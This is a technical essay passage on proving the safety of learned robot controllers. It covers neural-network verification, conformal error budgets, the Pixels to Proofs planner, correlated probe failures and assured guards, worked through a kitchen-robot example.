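The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has objected that safety cannot be proved in an open world, where things can turn up that nobody listed in advance. A customer might pour brandy into the pan and light it, or a child might leave a plastic toy on the hob. A proof covers the situations its model can describe, and a bound on the error rate covers the situations the calibration data could have contained. In the notation above, $\rho$ isn't zero in such a world, and no one can say how large it is.

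This is right as a claim about unconditional safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The best reply is that if the system can recognise when the proof's conditions no longer hold and fall back on something safe, the proof doesn't need to list everything that can happen. Testable learning shows that such recognition is possible for some classifiers. The algorithm needs no assumptions about the new inputs, and it either certifies its error rate or issues no certificate.

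How well the reply works depends on how the surprise affects the latents. Burning brandy probably changes the latents, so a test may detect it. An induction hob that heats pans without any visible sign changes what the latents mean. $\lambda$ covers this kind of change, and no test on unlabelled latents can detect it. Some surprises never reach the latents, like the block in the maze, which the planner's encoder left out.

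The reply also depends on there being a safe fallback. A car can often pull over, and a robot arm can usually stop moving. But in the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, the danger came from doing nothing.

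## Verifying the probe with formal methods

The bounds so far all come from samples, so they can miss a kind of case that the sample lacked. A proof about a network's weights can cover every input in an infinite set, whether or not anyone has photographed it. Neural-network verification is the field that produces such proofs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem. For a network $\Phi$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $S$ of unacceptable outputs, the verifier has to show that

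$$\Phi(x) \notin S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

For a probe, $\Phi(x)$ is a score and $S$ contains the scores on the wrong side of the threshold.

### A linear probe

Let the probe's weights be $w = (3, 4)$, and suppose a latent $z$ scores $p(z) = 2$, with the threshold at 0. Since $w$ has length 5, moving the latent by a distance $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by at most $5\varepsilon$:

$$\text{lowest score} = 2 - 5\varepsilon.$$

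For a disturbance of size 0.3, the lowest score is 0.5, so one multiplication proves that the probe labels infinitely many latents "safe". For a disturbance of size 0.5, the lowest score is $-0.5$, and the calculation also gives the latent with that score, $z - (0.3, 0.4)$.

The probe premise requires the same kind of result in the opposite direction. A false-safe reading occurs when the pan is overheated but the probe reads it as safe, so the engineer wants to show that an overheated pan's score can't rise to the threshold. If such a pan scores $-2$, a disturbance of size 0.3 can raise its score to at most $-0.5$.

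The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If each coordinate can be off by 0.3 independently, the score can fall by $0.3 \times (3 + 4) = 2.1$, to $-0.1$. Verifiers often describe sets by zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines by a centre $c$ and some directions $g_1, g_2, \dots$, called generators. The zonotope contains every point that one can reach from $c$ by adding each generator multiplied by a number between $-1$ and 1. The lowest score of a linear probe over a zonotope is exactly

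$$p(c) - \sum_i |w \cdot g_i|.$$

With the single generator $(0.4, -0.3)$, the latent can move by 0.5, but $w \cdot g = 1.2 - 1.2 = 0$, so the score stays at 2. A fixed margin for disturbances of size 0.5 would have rejected this harmless case.

Small nonlinear probes are still manageable. A probe with 16 ReLU units has at most 65,536 combinations of units being on or off, and it is linear within each. With 300 units, there can be around $10^{90}$ combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means whatever they prove is true, but they can fail to prove something true.

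### From images to latents

A proof that starts from images has to bound every latent the encoder can produce from them, so it involves all of the encoder's weights. The usual method is bound propagation, in which the verifier encloses the inputs in a simple set, computes a set guaranteed to contain the first layer's outputs, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the probe's score.

The enclosures get looser with depth. Suppose each layer turns $(x, y)$ into $(x + y,\; x - y)$, and both numbers start between $-1$ and $1$. After two layers the outputs are $2x$ and $2y$, which lie between $-2$ and $2$. A verifier that keeps only an interval for each number computes a range of $-2$ to $2$ after one layer and $-4$ to $4$ after two, because the intervals don't record that both numbers depend on the same $x$ and $y$. The ratio of the computed width to the true width doubles every two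 layers, so after 20 layers the intervals are about 1,000 times too wide.

Zonotopes avoid this loss because they carry the shared dependence through linear layers exactly, but they lose precision at ReLU units whose input may have either sign. For an input $x$ between $-1$ and 1, a standard enclosure puts the output between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. This allows outputs down to $-0.5$, although a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number. The verifier can make the enclosure exact by treating positive and negative inputs separately, but splitting 30 units this way produces about a billion cases.

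Bounds on a network's overall sensitivity have a similar problem because their overestimates compound across layers, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes. The best bounding method can also depend on the model's size. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a more elaborate method beat plain intervals on small models but did worse on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The paper's GPT-2 certificates cover attention in the first two layers, not the model's final output.

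If a world model has a memory, as Dreamer's does, a bound on its current latent must also account for earlier images and actions.

### What current tools can prove

Developers of verification tools compare them in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 main sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, either with a proof or with a counterexample. These are some of its results:

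| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
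| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, but the tool settled only 123 of the 200 problems when every pixel value could change by 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Ladner and colleagues caution that this set leaves out most cases with counterexamples, so unsound tools may go undetected.

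Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of verification problems uses classifiers trained specifically to make proofs possible, on small images with ten classes. The wider of two networks tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 85% of the unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 60% correct under every allowed change. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were about 57% and 35%. Even with better proofs, these networks would be too inaccurate for a use that requires a miss rate of 0.1%.

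The verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output a proof with each claim that a property holds. This would help a safety argument because a separate, simpler program could then check the proof.

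### Images near a given image, or from a renderer

The main obstacle is choosing $X$, and better tools would not remove it. The engineer would like $X$ to be all images that show a pedestrian, or all images of overheated pans, but because of the perception gap, neither set has a formula. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) write in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established method for mathematically modelling the range of images a system might meet in the real world. Language models raise the same difficulty. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, proving a property for all inputs is tractable only if the set of inputs has a symbolic description.

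Actual proofs therefore use a different set that does have a formula. Most of the image problems in the competition take a given photograph and allow every pixel to change slightly. For a photograph of a hot pan, such a proof shows that no change within the allowed range makes the probe read "safe". This covers sensor noise well, but a brighter lamp might raise every pixel by 2% of the full range, about five times the change allowed in the vision-transformer problems. The proof also shows only that the probe gives nearby images the same reading as the original. If the probe already misreads a smokeless hot pan, a verifier may well prove that it misreads every nearby image too.

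With a renderer, verification can cover more realistic changes to an image. One set of competition problems uses dense point clouds of indoor scenes, from which software can project the image for any camera position. The task is to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same while the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved this in 93 of 100 cases and refuted it in 6. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 1/4,000 of a degree. The proofs also hold only for the point cloud and projection used, so they don't cover a steaming pan if the model leaves out steam.

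### Images from a learned generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. They replaced the camera with a generator $G$, a neural network trained to produce a runway image from four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with those four inputs.

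They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering commands that any generated image could cause, then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10°, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds.

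The same construction turns the probe premise into something a verifier can work on. If $n$ stands for the extra numbers and $N$ for their allowed range, the statement is

$$p(E(G(x, n))) \ge \eta \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every reachable } x \text{ and every } n \in N.$$

Every function in this statement is explicit. The unknown path $g$ from the pan to the image file no longer appears in the formula, but the argument now depends on the assumption that the generator can produce every image the camera might take.

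Katz and colleagues tried to measure how well their generator meets this condition. For each of the 10,000 training images, they computed the distance to the closest image the generator can produce. This exposed a bad generator that had learned to draw only the runway between the painted dashes. A proof based on that generator could have succeeded without covering any image with a visible dash.

Because the measure uses training images, it can't reveal anything missing from them, such as rain or a different runway. The better generator also doesn't reproduce the training images exactly, so the theorem may not cover any of them. To cover them, the proof would have to allow disturbances around every generated image at least as large as the measured distances. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated variation with noise to future work.

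The set $N$ also depended on the researchers' judgement. After the first verification results, they found that the generator often produced odd artefacts near the edges of its range, so they narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from between $-1$ and 1 to between $-0.8$ and 0.8. This removed 36% of the combinations but hardly affected the distances to the training images. The change was reasonable, but readers of the theorem need to know about it.

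The images were also very simple. They came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), to keep verification tractable, the study reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16 and replaced its original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

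Later generators are larger, but their output doesn't always match what users ask for. In another set of competition problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. As with a specification network, a proof establishes only that the two networks agree.

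### Sets of latent states

Designers can also choose an encoder that makes bounds easier to compute. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian restrict the encoder to be convex. According to Mootz and colleagues, this lets the method represent the regions of interest correctly in the latent space, where it verifies specifications about how the system behaves over time. Convexity generally helps with bounds because a convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the corners, and standard optimisation reliably finds its minimum. But the restriction doesn't help with an encoder that has already been trained, as Mootz and colleagues point out. It also requires a description of the regions of interest, and there is no such description for "pedestrian".

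Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, study how uncertainty about the state affects the probe's reading when the encoder is an ordinary one. In their simulation, a drone carrying a load that hangs from a rod must fly through a gate. The encoder compresses the 16 numbers of the state to 8, and three linear probes read the vertical clearance, the sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. Because sensors never give the exact state, the researchers enclose all the states the system could be in with a zonotope, pass it through the encoder, and compute each probe's lowest score with the formula given earlier.

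The check returned "safe" in 48.5% of evaluations when it covered only the estimated state, and in 44.4% when it covered the whole set. The difference of 4.1 percentage points comes from evaluations where the estimated state passed but the enclosure of possible latents included some that the probe scored as unsafe. The drone was not necessarily in danger in these cases, because its actual state may have been one of the safe ones, and the enclosure can include latents that no possible state produces. In flight, the drone passed the gate in all 5 trials with the set-based check, compared with 1 of 5 with the single-point check and 2 of 5 with a fixed margin. No single margin worked well because the margin needed differed by a factor of up to 12 between probes.

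The proof guarantees only the probe's sign over the whole uncertainty set at one moment. To show that the real drone stays safe, Wu and colleagues also need a bound on the latent model's errors. The largest error they measured was 2.46, and subtracting its effect makes all three safety margins negative, from $-0.67$ to $-2.33$, so the theorem does not certify the flights. The encoder also received the physical state directly instead of images.

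Mootz and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from that of a fiber, the set of states that share a latent. A better sensor, such as a more accurate thermometer, shrinks the set of states that fit the measurements, but two pans with the same latent still share it.

### Proofs from an account of the mechanism

Proofs might be more feasible if they used knowledge of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this approach on small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. If such a network takes four numbers between 0 and 63, a brute-force proof of its accuracy runs all 16.8 million inputs. If researchers know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, the proof can instead check about 4,000 pairs to see whether the network attends sufficiently more to the larger number,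 and then check that the copying works.

The rest of the network also contributes small effects that the account doesn't cover, and a proof has to allow for their worst case. Gross and colleagues identified the accumulation of these errors as a main obstacle. An encoder that reads heat from a camera image would presumably have many more such errors. Gross and colleagues also had a precise statement to prove from the start, because "largest", unlike "pedestrian", has a formula.

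Later work proves properties of the explanation itself. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verifiers to find circuits, small parts of a network that suffice for some behaviour. They prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They also give related guarantees that this agreement holds under certain changes to internal activations and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. A circuit can satisfy the theorem while reproducing the whole network's errors, such as mistaking smoke for heat.

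### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something else, that the choice of circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of images that show the concept, and replacing a few images can change the result. Anani and colleagues randomly delete a share $p_{\text{del}}$ of the images, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if they can establish, with 99.9% confidence, that the search selects it with a probability above $\tau$. The circuit then stays the same under any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of images, where

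$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

The main vision experiments use $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which makes the fraction about 1.17, so the certificate covers a single change to the set of images. Larger sets allow values of $r$ up to 59.

Dropping unstable components removed some correlates. For the class "digital watch", the discarded components responded mostly to hands and wrists, while the certified ones responded to watch faces. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. However, this accuracy is measured only on images of the target class, so a circuit that labelled every picture a watch would score 100%.

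Anani and colleagues claim more than their theorem proves when they conclude that their circuits "provably reflect the concept". A correlate that appears in nearly all the examples is also stable. In the earlier example with 100 pans, a component that detects smoke is useful in almost every random subset, so the method may well certify it as part of the circuit for "overheated". Their impact statement more carefully describes the guarantees as relative to the chosen set of examples and the changes allowed to it.

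None of these proofs shows that the probe detects the concept it is named after. If someone renamed the probe's output from "cool" to "smokeless", the weights would stay the same, so every theorem about disturbed images, latent sets and circuits would remain true, whichever name is right. A proof relative to a generator comes closer to showing that the name is right, because the pan's temperature is one of the generator's inputs. But the generator learned what a pan at 260 °C looks like from images with thermometer readings, so the proof, like the probe, depends on labelled examples.

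## Adding up the errors of the whole argument

Someone approving a kitchen robot wants a single probability that it will overheat a pan while cooking a meal. The checks described so far give separate error rates for the probe, the world model and the labels, and most of these rates apply to only one step or hazard.

### From separate rates to one bound

Four things can go wrong at each step $t$:

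- $M_t$: the real latent differs from the predicted one by more than the verifier allowed for.
- $F_t$: the probe reads "safe" on a state that the thermometer would have labelled unsafe.
- $W_t$: the state is unsafe, but the thermometer would have labelled it safe.
- $U_t$: the situation is of a kind that the calibration data did not contain.

Suppose none of these events happens. The verifier has proved that the probe outputs "safe" on every latent within the allowed error, so it outputs "safe" on the real one. If the pan were overheated, its label would be either "unsafe", which is $F_t$, or "safe", which is $W_t$. Both are ruled out by assumption, so the pan is not overheated. The list includes $U_t$ because nobody has measured the other rates in unfamiliar situations, so the calculation has to count every such situation as a failure.

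The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. This is the union bound. If $m$, $f$, $w$ and $u$ are upper limits on the chances of the four events at any step, then

$$P(\text{overheated pan within } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; T\,(m + f + w + u).$$

The formula $(1-\epsilon)^n$ from Dalrymple and colleagues appears to give a stronger guarantee than the union bound. They state it for errors of the world model alone, but it also covers the probe's errors if $\epsilon$ stands for the whole sum $m + f + w + u$. For $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and 100 steps, both formulas guarantee a probability of safety of about 99%. For 10,000 steps, $(1-\epsilon)^n$ still guarantees about 37%, while the union bound guarantees nothing, since $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$.

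The two differ in what they assume about $\epsilon$. Multiplying $n$ factors of $1-\epsilon$ is correct if the chance of an error at each step is at most $\epsilon$ given that all earlier steps went well. Conformal calibration limits only the error rate at each step averaged over all runs, which is a weaker guarantee. The errors could be spread so that every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one, and every run fails. They could also all fall in one kitchen in 10,000, where the probe is wrong at every step, and the risk per run is only 0.01%. The average rate per step is the same in both cases, so an engineer who knows only that rate has to use the union bound.

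### A budget for one meal

Suppose a meal takes 50 steps and the manufacturer accepts a 1% chance of overheating the pan. That leaves 0.02% per step. If the probe could use all of it, conformal calibration would need at least

$$n \ge \frac{1}{0.0002} - 1 = 4{,}999$$

labelled hazards. To be 95% confident that this particular calibration set gives a low enough miss rate, the engineer would need about 15,000.

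The other three errors need a share too. The engineer can divide the 1% in any way, and it makes sense to give the largest shares to the errors that are most expensive to measure. Data on model errors are cheap, because the robot can compare each prediction with the next image and nobody has to label anything. One possible division is:

| Source of error | Share of the 1% | Allowed per step | Evidence needed |
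|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.1% | 0.002% | 49,999 recorded transitions |
| False-safe readings | 0.7% | 0.014% | 7,142 labelled hazards |
| Wrong labels | 0.1% | 0.002% | About 150,000 labels checked with a better thermometer, with no missed hazard |
| Unfamiliar situations | 0.1% | Counted per meal | About 3,000 meals in customers' kitchens, none of them unfamiliar |

The figures for the world model and the probe are the minimums for conformal calibration, and the other two come from the $3/n$ rule at 95% confidence. Unfamiliar situations are better counted per meal, because a kitchen with copper pans is unfamiliar for all 50 steps, and counting per step would use up 50 allowances. The checks' own chances of error also add up. If two checks each have a 5% chance of passing a component that is too unreliable, the chance that at least one does so can be as high as 10%.

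The budget so far assumes the worst about hazards, namely that one could arise at every step. A conformal bound on hazards limits the chance $\delta$ that the probe accepts a case given that the case is dangerous. If a share $\pi$ of the cases is dangerous, then

$$f = P(\text{dangerous and accepted}) \le \pi\,\delta.$$

If the robot's ordinary controller proposes a dangerous action in at most one step in a hundred, the allowance of 0.014% per step permits $\delta = 1.4\%$. The probe then needs only 71 labelled hazards instead of 7,142. The labels can also be less accurate. They may now miss 0.2% of the hazards, and checking this takes about 1,500 hazards.

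Frequent hazards have the opposite effect. In the maze study, where 16.8% of the random actions were hazards, a miss rate of 2% means that about 0.34% of all actions are hazards that the filter accepts. Over an episode of 60 actions, the chance that the filter accepts at least one hazard is at most about 20%, by the union bound.

The engineer has to measure $\pi$ on the actions that a controller proposes before filtering, and that controller must not use the probe. If a planner uses the probe to choose its plans, every unsafe state it enters is one that the probe classified as safe. The miss rate among those states is therefore 100%, whatever $\delta$ was on the calibration hazards. The laboratory values of $\pi$ and $\delta$ are then of little use for estimating $f$.

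Calibrating on whole meals would remove the factor of 50. For each recorded meal in which a pan overheats, the engineer takes the lowest danger score among the overheated moments, and sets the threshold from these scores. With only 99 such meals, the filter has at most a 1% chance of missing a hazard anywhere in a new overheating meal. Kim and colleagues similarly gave each pour of rice a single score covering 16 steps. Because each meal contributes its lowest-scoring hazard, the threshold is lower and the filter causes more needless stops. Whole recorded meals must also be exchangeable with those in use, which is a strong assumption for a robot whose planner may change.

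### *Pixels to Proofs*

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to combine these parts in one robot controller. In the three tasks with safety constraints, an encoder turns each camera image into a latent of 5 or 12 numbers. The model's state consists of these numbers and their changes since the previous image. A small network predicts the next state from the current state and the action.

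They measure the prediction error $e$, the difference between the real next state and the predicted one, on recorded transitions. A matrix $\Sigma$ describes the directions in which the errors tend to be large. Conformal calibration then supplies a number $q$ such that a new error lies in the set

$$\{\, e : e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e \le q \,\}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

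The probe in this design is called a constraint checker. To train it, Nath and colleagues rendered images of permitted and forbidden situations, labelled them using the simulator's rule and fitted a small classifier to the frozen latents. For one task the classifier is linear, with 12 weights and a constant. They set its threshold $\eta$ from held-out forbidden images. They also fitted an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states, and the planner must stay inside this in-domain region.

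The planner uses system level synthesis, a control method that chooses a path together with rules for correcting deviations from it. From the error sets it computes a tube around the path that should contain every state the robot might actually reach. The whole tube has to pass the checker. If $c$ is the checker's score and $\zeta_k$ the planned state at step $k$, the condition is

$$c(\zeta_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k,$$

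where $\tau_k$ is the most by which the score can fall within the tube, computed from a linear approximation. This is the same kind of margin as the one that ruled out the cool pan after 25 steps. Here the planned corrections can stop the errors from building up, so the margin need not keep growing. The planner looks 5 or 10 steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again.

There were three simulated tasks with a safety constraint. In the reacher task, a two-joint arm had to reach a goal without folding its second joint into a forbidden range of angles. In the cube task, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm. In the rope task, two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle shaped like a speed bump. The table gives the share of trials without a violation:

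| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Checker and in-domain region, no tubes | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Checker only | 100% | 25.0% | 77.8% |
| Latent safety filter, as in Nakamura and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Latent Policy Barrier, which favours states close to recorded safe ones | 0% | 0% | 57.2% |
| No safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |

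The full method also reached the goal without a violation in 100%, 94.3% and 88.6% of the trials, so its safety did not come from staying still.

Most of the improvement on the cube task came from the tubes. Without them, the safety rate fell from 94.3% to about 30% with the same checker and threshold. The in-domain region made no consistent difference. Adding it to the checker helped slightly with the cube, but the safety rate for the rope was lower with it.

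The tests were small, with 35 combinations of start and goal per task. Even with no violations in 35 trials, the true violation rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. For the cube task, which had two violations, it could be as high as about 17%. Nath and colleagues adapted the two rival safety methods themselves. Their experiment on real robot arms tested the planner without the safety constraint.

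### Which errors the theorem covers

The theorem in *Pixels to Proofs* states that the robot's real latent states and actions stay inside their tubes over the planning horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof, in Appendix C, uses a union bound. The prediction error leaves its calibrated set with probability at most $\delta/T$ at each step, so the probability that it leaves at any of the $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. In the notation above, this covers only $M_t$, not the other three errors.

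The planner also keeps the tube inside a "safe set", which Nath and colleagues define as the states on which the checker scores at least $\eta$. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that the checker will keep outputting "safe", a conclusion that would hold even if the checker had learned the wrong concept.

The checker's threshold is separately guaranteed to catch a new forbidden image with probability at least one minus a chosen error level. This guarantee applies to one hazard at a time, and only if future hazards are exchangeable with the held-out ones. The held-out images came from configurations that the researchers sampled in the forbidden region, but apart from errors in the model, the planner can enter a forbidden state only where the checker fails to recognise it. The exchangeability assumption is therefore weakest for the hazards the planner could enter. The theorem does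 not add the checker's error allowance to the model's, so there is no proven figure for the chance of a real violation.

Even the part about the model rests on assumptions:

- The prediction errors that occur while the planner is in control must be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. The calibration data came from expert demonstrations, and Nath and colleagues argue that these resemble what the planner does. According to their appendix, the demonstrations were the same ones they used to train the models. If the model had already seen those transitions, its errors on them would probably be too small.
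- The error set at the real state must fit inside the one computed at the planned state. This is automatic for the cube and the rope, where the researchers used one fixed shape for the errors, but not for the reacher, where the shape varies.
- The corrections must work for a linear approximation of the learned dynamics. The theorem contains no term for the error of that approximation.

The chosen levels are also lenient. Nath and colleagues set the model's error level to 0.1 for the reacher and the cube and to 0.4 for the rope. If this is the allowance for a whole 10-step horizon, the rope's tube contains the real states over that horizon with a probability of at least 60%. The recorded rope episodes average about 80 steps, or eight horizons. Eight allowances of 40% add up to 320%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run of that length, and the robot's record of 35 safe runs is better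 evidence than the bound.

The in-domain region addresses unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't limit how often they occur, and an encoder can map an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent. Wrong labels hardly matter for the angle and the height, because the simulator provides their exact values. For the rope, the rule relies on an estimate of how far the rope sags, so some labels near the obstacle may be wrong.

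### Why a second probe on the same latent adds little

To shrink $f$, an engineer could require two probes to agree, but can multiply their miss rates only if the probes fail independently, as with redundant software. Dalrymple and colleagues attach the same condition to their example of a car that detects objects with different sensors.

Suppose an encoder gives one overheated pan in a thousand the same latent as a cool pan that the robot must be able to use. Any probe that approves the cool pan then approves the overheated one too. Suppose two probes that approve the cool pans also each miss 0.1% of the other overheated pans, independently of each other. Each probe then misses about 0.2% of overheated pans. Multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.0004%, but both probes miss the same pan about 0.1% of the time, which is 250 times as often.

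Separate latents for every pan would not be enough to make the failures independent. Let $\theta_1(x)$ and $\theta_2(x)$ be the chances that two separately trained probes miss the overheated pan $x$. Averaging over all such pans gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The covariance is positive when pans that are hard for one probe tend to be hard for the other. This will usually happen when the probes share an encoder and training labels. For example, both may rely on smoke and miss the same smokeless pans.

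If the two probes are calibrated separately, the engineer can conclude only that both miss the same hazard no more often than the better probe misses one alone. To support a stronger claim, the engineer can treat the pair as a single probe, using the higher of the two danger scores and calibrating that score on held-out hazards. This is valid however strongly the probes' failures depend on each other, but it takes as many labelled hazards as calibrating one probe to the same level.

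In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call multiplying failure rates simplistic, even for separately designed perception systems. They accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones. But like Butler and Finelli, they see no feasible way to test for independence, and they add that some situations are hard to interpret. Their example is a pedestrian whom another car threw under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, an event that was probably not in any test set.

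### A second sensor with its own detector

The most direct way to make failures less alike is to give the safety check different information, as the infrared camera did in the wax experiment. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a safety system with its own sensors and a simpler representation of the road. It wouldn't need to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians, and could put an oversized box around every object. A separate safety encoder on the same camera, like the one in the maze study, needs no extra sensor, but it can't recover what the camera never recorded.

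Besides paying for the sensor, developers have to decide what the robot does when the detectors disagree. If stopping is safe, the robot can stop whenever either detector raises the alarm, but it will then stop for the false alarms of both. Merging the detectors' outputs can introduce new errors. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the classification kept changing between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so the software never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this car merged its sensor data particularly poorly. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to give assurance for those either.

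### A monitor that people can assure

A thermostat that cuts the power at 220 °C protects the pan without any probe, if the heat still stored in the hob plate can't then overheat the pan. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a component an assured guard. Engineers build it by conventional methods, without machine learning in its sensing or its actions, so that they can understand it completely. A drone that must stay inside a set airspace can also have an assured guard, based on ordinary navigation equipment.

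The advantage is that people can know more about the guard before they test it. If engineers know only that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ without failing is about even. But Bloomfield and Rushby write that if examining the design has made engineers 95% confident that it contains no faults, $n$ hours without a failure make another $10n$ likely. Engineers can't gain that kind of confidence in an encoder by reading its weights.

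With a guard in place, the safety argument requires much less reliability from the probe. Suppose the pan would pass 220 °C in one meal in ten, and the probe catches 98% of these cases in time. The thermostat then cuts in once in 500 meals. A 2% miss rate is far too high for the probe to keep the pan safe on its own, but it is low enough that the thermostat rarely interrupts cooking.

However, simple guards act crudely and cover few dangers. In a shorter paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for automatic emergency braking in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the system may brake needlessly, brake harder than an earlier warning would have required, or cause a rear-end collision. It also does nothing about other kinds of accident, and an American study sorted crashes with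 human drivers into 37 categories. Likewise, the thermostat doesn't stop the arm from hitting the wooden block.

An additional learned safety system can make the harsh interventions rarer. Suppose a car's main system mistakes an object on the road for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would slam on the brakes at the last moment. An additional system with its own perception might see an unidentified obstacle earlier and change lanes. If the additional system shared the main system's perception, as a probe on the planner's latent does, it would make the same mistake.

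Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative", but their position on this point is close to that of Dalrymple and colleagues, who also include run-time monitors and a backup system in their example of a self-driving car. The backup has a smaller safety specification and depends on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

### A specification for the whole system

An engineer can also check the robot as a whole against the requirement that the pan stays below 250 °C, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues credit to Seshia and colleagues. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sets the goal of strong, ideally provable, assurance that an AI-based system meets mathematical requirements. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a software toolkit for systems whose perception component nobody can specify. The toolkit runs that component inside a simulation of the whole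 system, for instance with rendered camera images, and checks whether the system meets its requirement.

Testing the whole robot avoids the need for an error budget. If it cooks 299 meals in representative kitchens without overheating a pan, its failure rate per meal is at most 1% with 95% confidence. An error in the probe, the model or the planner counts only if it causes a pan to overheat. However, the result applies only to that version of the robot, in kitchens like those in the test. Because this is a test and not a proof, showing a very low failure rate would also take an impractical number of meals.

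A proof about the whole system still needs an assumption about each part. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task as $M \models P$ (the system $M$ satisfies the property $P$) and asks what one can assert about a neural network inside $M$. Seshia and colleagues propose to derive such assertions automatically from the requirement for the whole system. The result could be weaker than the probe premise. Suppose a pan heats by 2 °C a second, the camera takes one image a second, and the robot lifts the pan at the first "unsafe" reading above 230 °C. If lifting takes no time, the pan passes 250 °C only after about ten wrong readings in a row, so the system can tolerate the probe misreading single images. But ten images of one smokeless pan are nearly identical, so the engineer can't multiply ten small error rates and has to measure how often the probe misses an entire heating.

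### A world model with audited variables

The last option is to replace the learned latent with variables that people have checked. Level 3 on the scale of world models that Dalrymple and colleagues use consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, even if a machine wrote them. A language model can write such models as probabilistic programs. In a kitchen model of this kind, temperature and stored heat are named variables, so the verifier can evaluate the specification on predicted states without a probe on imagined latents.

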